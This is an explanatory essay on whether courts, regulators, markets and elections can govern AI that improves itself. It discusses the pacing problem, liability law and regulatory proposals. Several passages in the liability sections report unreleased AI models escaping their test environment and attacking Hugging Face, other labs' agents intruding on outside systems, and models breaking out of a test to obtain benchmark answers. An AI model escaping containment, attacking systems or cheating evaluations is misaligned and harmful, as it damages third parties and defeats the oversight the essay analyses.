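# Can existing legal, economic and democratic institutions govern AI that improves itself faster than regulators can track?

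## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the engineering for the next AI systems. Laws, government agencies, courts, markets and elections still work at human speed, and their designers assumed that only people could reason. Whether these institutions can govern AI is as much a question for lawyers, economists and political scientists as for computer scientists, and they disagree partly because they use the same words for different things.

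An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles through which people decide and act together, such as a court, an agency, a stock market or an election. A regulator is a public body that a legislature has assigned to make and enforce detailed rules in one field, as a medicines agency does for drugs. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading examples in 2026.

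### How a rule comes about

Most rules start when someone notices a problem through an accident, a run of complaints or a scientist's warning. Officials or legislators study the problem, and if they think it is serious enough, the legislature passes a statute. The statute usually states a duty in general terms and leaves the details to a regulator. In the European Union the Commission proposes the statute, and the Parliament and the Council of member governments must both agree to it.

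A regulator then works out the details, commonly through the "notice-and-comment" method, which Margan describes in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries. The regulator spends months or years on a draft, publishes it, reads comments from companies and citizens, revises the draft and issues the final rule. As a shortcut, a regulator can put a minor rule straight into effect if nobody objects within a set number of days. An EU statute can also let the Commission alone amend the statute's less essential parts, although the Parliament or the Council can block the change. Once a rule is in force, the regulator inspects and fines, and anyone it fines can go to court, where a judge may strike down the penalty or the rule itself.

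Much of this delay is deliberate. Margan writes that regulators wait partly because early rules can stifle a young technology, and partly because many inventions fail before they need any rules. The comment period gives a hearing to the people a rule will bind, and court review protects them from an agency that exceeds its authority. Removing a stage to save a year also removes the benefit it was meant to provide.

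### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Some lag between an invention and its rules is normal. The pacing problem is the gap that results when a technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant described it in 2011, before the current AI boom, and included robotics and biotechnology among his examples. In Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), Tekla Emborg quotes Marchant on "successive waves of technical change" and suggests that AI would now head the list of examples.

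Whether regulators can keep up depends on how fast the technology changes relative to how fast they can make rules. Suppose a rule takes three years to make. If the technology changes significantly every ten years, the rule has about seven useful years. If it changes every year, the rule is three generations out of date when it takes effect, and a regulator that immediately starts again will be just as late the next time. Margan calls this a moving target and notes that the traditional process aims for rules that need no later change, which makes the mismatch worse.

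David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma is about when to control a technology. Early on, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the technology's effects to choose the right control or justify imposing it. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and households rely on the technology, and control has become difficult. Some companies deliberately exploit this later difficulty. Margan gives the example of Uber, which grew while its legality was in doubt until it had too many users for a ban to be practical, then mobilized those users to lobby for friendlier rules.

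The two ideas overlap, but a slow technology can also produce Collingridge's dilemma. Speed makes the dilemma worse because it shortens the period in which people know enough to act and can still do so easily. Aza Raskin and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, quoted by Emborg, describe a further difficulty with AI: "nukes don't make stronger nukes, but AI makes stronger AI".

### Good's argument and the scale of self-improvement

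The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the idea of self-improving AI its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted this passage in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) and thought Good had stopped short of its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would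 not be a tool for people, any more than people are tools for rabbits.

Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates the core of the argument as each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn, but the claim that this would continue needs support. Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, so each generation may be harder to improve than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a condition for the gains to keep growing. Its "recursive reproduction number" compares the extra research productivity from a small improvement with the growing difficulty of the next one, much as an epidemic's reproduction number counts the new infections each case causes. The threshold is 1. In a simplified example, if each gain leads to another 0.8 times as large, a first gain of 1 leads to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on, and the gains run out after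 adding up to 5. If the factor is 1.2, the gains grow for as long as the factor holds. On this account, no particular level of intelligence marks the turning point, so a regulator who waits for "human-level" AI before acting may be watching the wrong measure.

Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for the process in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. The word "self" misleads many readers, because no program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through a whole organisation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers. Improvement can also come from better training data and the division of labour among many AI agents, as well as from changes to code, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

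Self-improvement has many partial forms short of the full loop. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, arranges the work of AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then coming up with ideas, and at the top strategy, which means deciding what to work on. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classifies self-improvement by who checks the changes. A person may review every change, an automatic test may score the changes while people audit the results, or the system may make, test and adopt changes with no human review. Together, the two accounts give a rough scale for the partial forms.

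| Step | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Suggests code and finds bugs | Do the research and review each change |
| Delegation | Writes and runs code, and carries out experiments that people specify | Choose the experiments and audit the results |
| Directed research | Forms hypotheses, and designs and runs its own experiments | Choose the problem and the measure of success |
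| Full recursive self-improvement | Designs, trains and checks its successor | Oversee from outside, if they can |

In late 2026, frontier developers are between delegation and directed research, and people still set the direction. One of these developers, Anthropic, is developing AI about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, according to an independent analysis reported by AP (2026).

Anthropic writes of the last step, in *When AI builds itself*, that "we are not there yet", but adds that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. People disagree about whether the earlier steps lead there. At the Georgetown workshop, some saw the start of Good's feedback loop, and others saw a tool comparable to the spreadsheet. Salvaggio (2026) is sceptical in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that AI has improved most at tasks a computer can mark right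 or wrong, and that skill at those tasks need not carry over to the judgement that research also takes. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-improvement, in which a system improves against a fixed standard set by somebody else, from the unbounded kind, in which the system also rewrites the standard. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded. As long as people control the standard, a government has somebody to whom it can address a rule.

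### What institutions assume about people

The human-superiority assumption is the premise that no party an institution deals with reasons better than people do, that none reasons faster, and that human minds cannot be replaced. Each of these can fail while the others hold. Constitutions don't state this assumption because their drafters had no reason to.

Oversight depends partly on the overseer being able to understand what it oversees, as when an inspector reads the accounts or a judge follows an expert witness. Toner and colleagues report that researchers already find it hard to understand fully what today's AI systems produce, and they expect automation to leave fewer results that people can read and less time to read them. Anthropic had a mild form of this problem when AI began writing most of its code and human review became a bottleneck. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change.

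Institutions don't always need to know as much as those they govern. Bank supervisors know less about a bank than its traders do, but they can close much of that gap by hiring a former trader. If the gap is between people and machines, the only source of comparable expertise may be another machine, and someone would have to decide whether to trust it.

Institutions also assume that events move slowly enough for people to respond. A notice-and-comment period makes sense only if the technology under discussion is still current when the comments are in. Toner and colleagues argue that faster progress makes it harder for researchers, executives, officials and the public to notice a dangerous ability, understand it and step in. The gap between the models that companies use internally and those the public can see may also widen. Some institutional schedules cannot be sped up at all. Anthropic observes,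 for example, that greater intelligence does not allow anyone to hold an election before the constitution permits it.

The remaining part is that human work and judgement are indispensable. Employers need workers, armies need soldiers, and treasuries need people who earn wages and pay tax on them. Ordinary people get much of their influence over the powerful from being needed in these ways. Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to predict what an economy looks like once human labour stops being competitive. In 1993, Vinge attributed a blunter view to the engineer Eric Drexler, that with powerful enough technology, governments might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". This part can fail while the other two hold. A machine that does routine office work cheaply may be easy to understand and slow to change, but it still takes away clerks' bargaining power.

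### Too fast and too capable

Writers on AI governance often confuse two problems. One is that AI may change so fast that rules are out of date by the time they take effect. The other is that AI may be so capable that people cannot check it, match it or do without it, however long they have had to prepare.

The EU's AI Act faced the first problem but not the second. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out after the Commission wrote that draft and reached 100 million users in two months, and negotiators were still arguing over how to cover such models in the last weeks of the talks. The ChatGPT of that time could not reason better than the officials drafting the law.

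Anthropic also considers the opposite case, in which AI stays at its mid-2026 level. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, given to selected organisations to help them secure their software, found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks. The main difficulty shifted from finding flaws to repairing them quickly enough. Even if no better model ever followed, a regulator with ten years to write a rule would still have to deal with a system that finds vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them.

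The example also shows that "fast" can describe how quickly a system works or how quickly it changes, and a system can work fast without changing at all. Vinge called a mind that only runs faster than ours "weak superhumanity" and one that is better in kind "strong superhumanity". He remarked that a dog's mind run at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight. For an overseer who cannot keep up, both kinds are problems of capability, which faster lawmaking does not solve.

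The two problems therefore need different remedies. Faster rulemaking helps when AI changes too fast, but does little when people cannot understand the system. Slower development gives people more time to prepare, but unless development stops at some point, it still leads to the same capable system later. Recursive self-improvement would bring both problems at once, which is probably why so many people treat them as one.

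The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds broad agreement that AI able to improve itself needs a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". Some disagree that a new kind is needed, and hold that existing laws, courts and agencies can adapt to AI as they did to earlier technologies. Others think that regulation must be rebuilt to work much faster, with new powers and its own AI tools. A third group wants a verified agreement to slow AI development to a speed that institutions can keep up with. Still others believe that institutions depend on people being needed, and that AI will undermine them by replacing human work and judgement, at whatever speed that happens.

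## The view that existing institutions can adapt

Most people who hold this view expect AI to have large effects. Its best-known advocates, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compare AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will spread, bring benefits and cause problems much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They call it "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and don't think staying in control requires drastic new policies.

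The case for this view consists of three independent arguments. The first is that institutions set the pace at which AI takes effect, however fast AI itself improves. The second is that people have long governed markets and bureaucracies, which process more information than any person could follow. The third is that the general law of negligence, defective products and fraud concerns conduct and harm, so nobody has to rewrite it for each new model.

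### Deployment at the speed of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the steps needed before those methods matter. Companies must turn a method into products, and people and firms must decide to use them. Whole industries then have to reorganise, often with new norms and laws. This reorganisation, called diffusion, took decades in past cases.

Suppose a diagnostic tool takes one year to invent and nine years to test, license and fit into hospital routine. If AI cuts invention to a week, hospitals get the tool in a little over nine years instead of ten. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

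A good deal of history supports this view, because new technologies have often been slow to take effect. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and jobs to benefit from it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since developers could only move to harder conditions once the cars handled easier ones safely. A sepsis-detection tool from the software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, which gives doctors good reason to be slow to trust similar tools.

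Figures on use also fit the argument. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are old, but Narayanan and Kapoor note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, still found ordinary economic growth and unemployment below five per cent in the spring of 2026.

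Law adds to the delay. *Human-by-Law*, Rinehart's (2026) article for the American Enterprise Institute, classifies the ways American law reserves a role for a human.

| What the law reserves for people | Example |
|---|---|
| Doing the work at all | About a fifth of jobs need a formal certificate, and a federal court upheld North Carolina's limits on drone mapping by operators without a surveyor's licence |
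| Being present | Freight trains must carry two crew members |
| Making the decision | A doctor must give the final diagnosis, even if AI summarised all the evidence |
| Holding the controls | Airliners need a pilot and a copilot, however much the autopilot does |
| Answering for the result | Company officers certify regulatory filings, and brokers must supervise their trading algorithms |

Legislators keep adding to the list. Rinehart counts seven states that in the past year passed laws requiring human involvement in insurance decisions.

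A required signature doesn't guarantee that the signer has thought about the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when a person must approve every AI decision, either the person tends to become a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. Legislatures can also weaken or repeal these rules, and politicians who fear losing a race with China may do so. Even the view's supporters want to loosen some of the rules. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain about resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and ask how drug testing could go faster.

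### Harm from models nobody had deployed

All of this concerns the use of AI outside the company that builds it. Nothing on Rinehart's list would stop a frontier developer from setting thousands of AI agents to work on its own research, because that doesn't require a hospital or licensing board to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

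The events of July 2026 count against that reply. New Vision's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that two unreleased OpenAI models under test left their confined environment, went onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) notes that by October, agents operated by Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on outside systems. If a model with a route to the internet counts as already deployed, then deployment includes much of what happens in a laboratory, where the licences and habits that slow AI down in hospitals don't apply.

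Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Their case for calm depends on whether defenders gain more from a new ability than attackers do. For years, programmers have had free tools that find software flaws at a scale no person can match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. So people have already lived through one jump to superhuman flaw-finding without banning the tools.

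They admit that it was a rough time, when fifteen-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines. Thompson, summarising their position, lists an early period of "safety chaos" as normal for a new technology. How reassuring that is depends on how bad the chaos gets, because patients may die if a hospital loses power, whereas a shopping site can be back the next day.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI that improves itself will still face obstacles that better technical design can't remove because they lie outside the system, such as the need to gather data from real-world experiments. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they and their colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected both papers that AI agents produced in six-day trials. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's account of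 slow diffusion. The July attack matters whoever is right about diffusion, because the models that carried it out were not superintelligent.

### Markets and bureaucracies as precedents

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that people already had to govern things they did not fully understand before AI existed. In *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they group AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy. Each takes in far more detail than a person could and reduces it to something simple enough to act on. A price sums up the work and materials behind a product, a census sorts millions of people into a few categories, and a language model condenses an enormous body of text. Farrell and Shalizi call such a summary a "coarse-graining" and stress that every one discards information, usually to somebody's advantage.

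Their example is the nineteenth-century Chicago grain market. Merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then learned to mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade. Farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to explain what was wrong with such a technical system. Illinois eventually regulated the elevators, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld its limits on their charges. On this view, institutions adapt roughly as Illinois did, late and after a fight, without anyone having understood the whole market.

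Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI could replace the agencies meant to govern it. Officials have to weigh goals that can't be measured on a common scale, as American planners did in the Second World War when they divided production between the military and civilians. More computing power doesn't provide a right answer to such questions, so they remain political.

However, markets and ministries consist of people. A legislative committee can summon a bank's officers, a prosecutor can offer a clerk immunity in return for evidence, and a court can jail a director, which makes other directors more careful. None of this works on an AI agent. Questioning the people who run it may not help much either. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own models were responsible, so for most of that week its executives could have told investigators little about the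 cause.

Farrell and Shalizi would say that this objection treats the model as a character with plans of its own. They see a large model as closer to a library or a market, which suggests questioning whoever built it, bought it or gave it the task. That approach works well for a benefits office that uses AI to sort claims, but less well when models break out of a test and obtain the answers to a benchmark, which OpenAI's developers had not anticipated.

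They do name some ways AI is harder to govern than its predecessors. Even a model's builders can't say exactly what information it discards. The model may give no sign that a case is unlike anything it has learned, whereas an official who meets an unfamiliar case can rethink the policy. People whom AI treats badly may end up like the farmers, sure that something is wrong but unable to say what.

### General law and the Hugging Face attack

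A statute about AI has to define AI, and that definition goes out of date. Older, general law avoids this problem because its tests don't mention any technology. In a negligence case, a court asks whether somebody took reasonable care; in a product case, whether the product was defective; and in a fraud case, whether somebody lied for gain. Narayanan and Kapoor add that steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all once competed by cutting corners on safety, and that such races end when the law makes companies bear the cost of the harm they do.

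*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) calls American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, a "ready-made framework" for deciding who pays when a model causes harm. The July attack is a fair test of this claim. Suppose Hugging Face sues OpenAI in California for $10 million, an invented figure, to cover the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing its systems.

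Hugging Face can't sue the models, so it sues the company that built and ran them, just as a postman bitten by a dog sues the owner.

Hugging Face must then show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. People who do something risky generally owe care to those they could foreseeably injure. But American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, so Hugging Face would want evidence of damage to its data or machines.

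The next issue is whether OpenAI was careless. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. If a properly sealed test network cost $200,000 and lowered the chance of a $10 million break-in from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it would prevent $400,000 of harm on average, so a company that went without it would be careless. It helps OpenAI's case that its developers hadn't foreseen the escape, but Porcaro recounts from press reports that the company didn't connect the attack with its own models until after Hugging Face had called the FBI, which weakens its case.

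Hand's test is also the best evidence for the claim that general law keeps up with technology. A more capable model makes a break-in more likely and more harmful, so the law requires more care without any new legislation. Developers can no longer call such an escape unforeseeable.

Hugging Face must also prove causation. Part of this is easy, because the attack would not have happened without the test. OpenAI could argue that the models' own choices broke the link between its carelessness and the damage, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. A court might well disagree, since the risk that a model will escape and do harm is what makes weak containment careless. Finally, the court would add up the losses and reduce the award if poor security at Hugging Face had contributed to them.

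Courts treat some activities, such as blasting with dynamite, as so dangerous that whoever carries them out pays for the damage however careful they were. Porcaro proposes treating advanced AI the same way, which would remove the argument about carelessness. Product liability fits this case badly because OpenAI hadn't sold the models to anyone, though it could matter a great deal if a customer's agent did the damage. Fraud would require a lie, such as telling customers that the test network was sealed when the company knew it wasn't.

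A lawyer can get this far without any statute on AI. But Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said his company wouldn't go to court for the time being, though he wanted companies held accountable, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). A public-interest law group sued instead in late September, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question, Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, also finds no clear answer in the law. It is uncertain how courts will apply the old tests to software that acts by itself, and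 only decided cases will settle that.

### Where liability runs out

Liability works only when the victim knows what happened and who is to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this by comparing self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car hits someone, the cause is usually plain and the maker soon faces consequences. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had a stronger safety record. With social media, researchers still argue about what harm the recommendation algorithms do, and neither courts nor customers have done much to discipline the companies. AI will produce cases of both kinds. There may also be nobody to sue, because corporate liability doesn't cover AI agents with no owner, as Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*.

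Courts also act after the harm. This hardly matters for a corrupted database, because money can put it right. It matters more when people have died, and most when the harm is larger than anyone's ability to pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own average loss is only $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even though prevention would be worth up to $10 billion to society. Compulsory insurance would make more money available for compensation, but no insurer could cover a trillion dollars.

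Narayanan and Kapoor accept that liability has limits. They agree with Marchant, who described the pacing problem, and his co-author Yvonne Stevens that liability suits AI better than trying to work out every risk in advance, but that the cause of a harm can be unclear and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful work. They also grant that a very large company might fail so badly that "it might take down civilization with it", in which case its bankruptcy would be no remedy. They propose keeping any one company from becoming that important. Spreading AI among many smaller firms would limit the damage each could do, though it would also leave victims suing poorer defendants.

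Laws that nobody updates can also produce odd results that no legislator chose. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites a study of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. American platforms removed deepfakes reported for breach of copyright but left up those reported for breach of privacy, because specific law backed only the copyright complaints. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that such stopgaps pile up like shortcuts in software, until each new rule takes more work than the last.

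### What the view's holders would change

Narayanan and Kapoor's main proposal is resilience, the ability of a system to take a shock and keep working. They recommend AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better checks on orders for synthetic biological material. They also want reporting of harmful incidents by companies, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government. These measures should help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor treat open model releases separately because these would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. According to a review in Jotwell, their caution about restricting future AI does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

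The July attack shows why incident reporting is on the list and how it could fail. A company can't report an attack it doesn't know it is responsible for, so a reporting rule depends on good monitoring. Expertise similarly depends on current information. Nagar and Eaves write that the technical information reaching many governments may be months or even years out of date, and they suggest government outposts near the developers, like the one the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has in Silicon Valley.

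These reforms all rely on the ordinary work of legislatures and agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the United States does badly. They blame vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades, and in May 2026 they could point to no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the debate support. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were writing that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change", whereas the 2025 essay had said that nothing drastic was necessary.

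Kapoor and Narayanan warned in May that governments which neglect resilience would resort to emergency measures. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. An old law let officials act quickly, but with little of the public process that normally gives a rule its legitimacy. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who describe the episode, conclude that Congress should stop stretching old laws and create a new expert agency.

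## The view that regulation must be rebuilt to work faster

Some lawyers and officials think regulation has the right aims but works too slowly. They would still have a legislature decide how much risk the public has to bear, and still require companies to show that they stay within that limit. But they would replace much of the current process, in which the legislature's decision has to pass through drafts, comment periods and lawsuits before it binds a company.

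Suppose that Larkspur, an imaginary company, finds that its newest model, which only its own staff use, can complete half of a set of research tasks that would each take a skilled person two months. Under ordinary rule-making, Larkspur has no duty to tell anyone, because no rule covers such a model. A regulator hears about the model from a journalist three months later and takes three years to draft, consult on and issue a rule. If Larkspur trains a new model every four months, it has trained nine more by the time the rule takes effect.

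### Duties that start with a measurement

A legislature can write a rule for a model that doesn't exist yet. It chooses a measurement and a level, and sets a duty for any company whose model reaches that level. Suppose a statute forbids companies to use a model like Larkspur's to build its successors until an outside tester has checked the safeguards. Larkspur must then stop that use on Monday and report its measurement within, say, three days. The tester repeats the measurement the following week, and the regulator decides from the findings whether the safeguards are good enough. Legislators would already have debated how dangerous such a model would be when they chose the level years earlier.

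Some frontier developers already set levels like this for themselves. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on OpenAI's safety framework, quotes the company's most serious threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches it by working as a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping that up for several months. The essay objects that OpenAI hasn't defined "generation" or said how many months "several" means. Because the pace must last several months, a company that took four weeks per generation, OpenAI's own example, could go through three generations in three months before crossing the threshold. The essay proposes halting development instead when a model's task horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, passes two months. An independent body would measure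 the horizon, which for Larkspur's model reaches that level on the Monday.

A threshold based on a single number is easy to check but may not cover every danger. Larkspur might speed up its research just as much with a thousand well-organised copies of a weaker model, none of them near the two-month level. The Institute for Security and Technology, which expects self-improvement to build up in a similar way, is working with developers, evaluators and government bodies to find usable thresholds. These could trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development, but nobody has yet agreed on the signals. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards and how to tell them from routine AI development. A threshold based on configurations could cover Larkspur's thousand copies, but an inspector would have to see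 how the company runs its research as well as test its best model.

Thresholds based on a model's size have a similar weakness. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 because it set strict standards by size without adequately considering whether a system would be used in high-risk settings. Legislators can reduce the problem by using several measurements and adding a general duty to report dangerous behaviour, but people can only write tests for dangers that someone has already thought of.

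### Private regulators that developers must hire

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want to create companies whose business is inventing such tests. They first proposed these "regulatory markets" in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments can't turn goals such as fairness into technical requirements fast enough. Governments therefore leave the details to private standards bodies, where most of the experts work for companies that will adopt the standards. Under one international standard, a business sets its own AI objectives, documents its progress and decides how to measure success. Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 for fourteen standards they studied, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts.

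In their scheme, a government first sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. The government then licenses several private regulators, either companies or non-profits, that can show their methods achieve the outcome. Every developer must hire one. The private regulator writes the tests, monitors the developer's systems and can impose fines with the government's authority. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence. Because all licensed regulators must achieve the same outcome, they compete on cost and efficiency, which should encourage them to invest in better methods.

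Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a deadline for every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed "red team", a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts would license red teams whose work justifies high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would decide what counts as high confidence and could demand more as methods of attack improve. Developers already hire outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research for this kind of testing.

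In such a market, Larkspur would have hired a private regulator long before the Monday, and the regulator's software would already be running tests inside Larkspur's systems. The software detects the new ability on Monday, and on Tuesday the regulator uses its contractual powers to restrict the model. By Friday the regulator's engineers have written a better test, which no official has to approve. The government sees the evidence at its next audit. If Larkspur finds the regulator too strict, it can switch to a rival, but the rival has to achieve the same outcome.

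The scheme could also work across borders without a treaty. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates each license the private regulators whose methods they trust. A company that makes facial recognition software then hires a regulator acceptable in the countries where it wants to sell.

A regulator whose customers can leave has a reason to please them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into bonds paid credit-rating agencies to grade the bonds, and could switch to a more generous agency. The agencies gave their top grade to many bonds that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark raise this case themselves and reply that no government body formally supervised the agencies and the law shielded them from liability for their errors, whereas a private regulator that did poor work could lose its licence.

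Hadfield and Clark also discuss Boeing's 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on faulty sensor readings and pushed their noses down. Hadfield and Clark blame poorly funded oversight, which government inspectors had repeatedly warned about before the crashes. Under their proposal, private regulators would be independent of the companies they check, unlike Boeing's employees, but would still depend on those companies' fees.

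Both replies assume that the government notices bad work in time. It probably can for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough to compare the accident rates of different regulators' clients. The rating agencies' mistakes stayed hidden while house prices rose and then came to light together. There is no such rate to compare for AI-assisted biological attacks, and an attack might be the first clear evidence that a red team had done its job badly. Government experts would therefore have to judge the tests themselves, which takes the technical knowledge that governments lacked in the first place. Hadfield and Clark admit that their scheme would only ease this shortage, and that it can't make an unwilling government regulate.

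There may also be too few customers. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers would struggle to support a competitive market. If six frontier developers were split equally among three regulators, each regulator would have two clients and lose half its income if one left. It would therefore have a strong reason not to restrict either client's best model.

### Delegated rules with an expiry date

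Governments can also speed up their own rulemaking. A legislature can let a regulator change details of a law, such as a threshold, and can set an expiry date for the rule or for the power to change it.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, works partly in this way. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. If better methods let Larkspur build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, the Commission can lower the threshold itself, though the Parliament and the Council have three months, or six if they ask for more time, to block the change. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable as those above it. The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts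 five years, then renews for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

Automatic renewal makes the expiry date a weak check, because legislators can extend the power by doing nothing. A stricter clause would end a rule unless legislators voted to keep it. That would clear away outdated rules, but a deadlocked parliament could let a necessary one lapse.

Faster rules also give the public less say. The public gets no comment period when a private regulator rewrites a test. Hadfield and Clark answer that the public, through its government, decides the outcome, and only the methods change quickly. They add that company managers now set the criteria without answering to the public.

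But choosing a method can mean making a political choice. Hadfield and Clark criticize standards bodies for this, because the bodies' statistical measures of bias help decide what counts as discrimination. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and public regulators decide that. A private regulator's test for bias would also help decide what counts as discrimination. The government could prevent this by defining discrimination precisely when it set the required outcome, but agreeing on that definition is slow.

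### AI that helps companies comply and regulators check

Much of the work of complying with rules is gathering data and writing reports, which AI can increasingly do. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to test models, compile the results, watch for incidents and notify regulators cheaply. The two generally take opposite sides on how much to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would make the trade-off less severe. They cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Governments have paperwork too, and a 2014 report found that the environmental impact statements US federal agencies must prepare before major projects took 1,675 days on average.

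O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature passes a law now but it takes effect only when AI tools have brought the cost of complying below a set level. Suppose the level is $10,000 for an annual safety report. An agency could test the available tools every few months, and the reporting duty would start once a tool could produce an adequate report for less than that. Small companies could then comply without a large legal department, and legislators could act early with less fear of stifling the industry.

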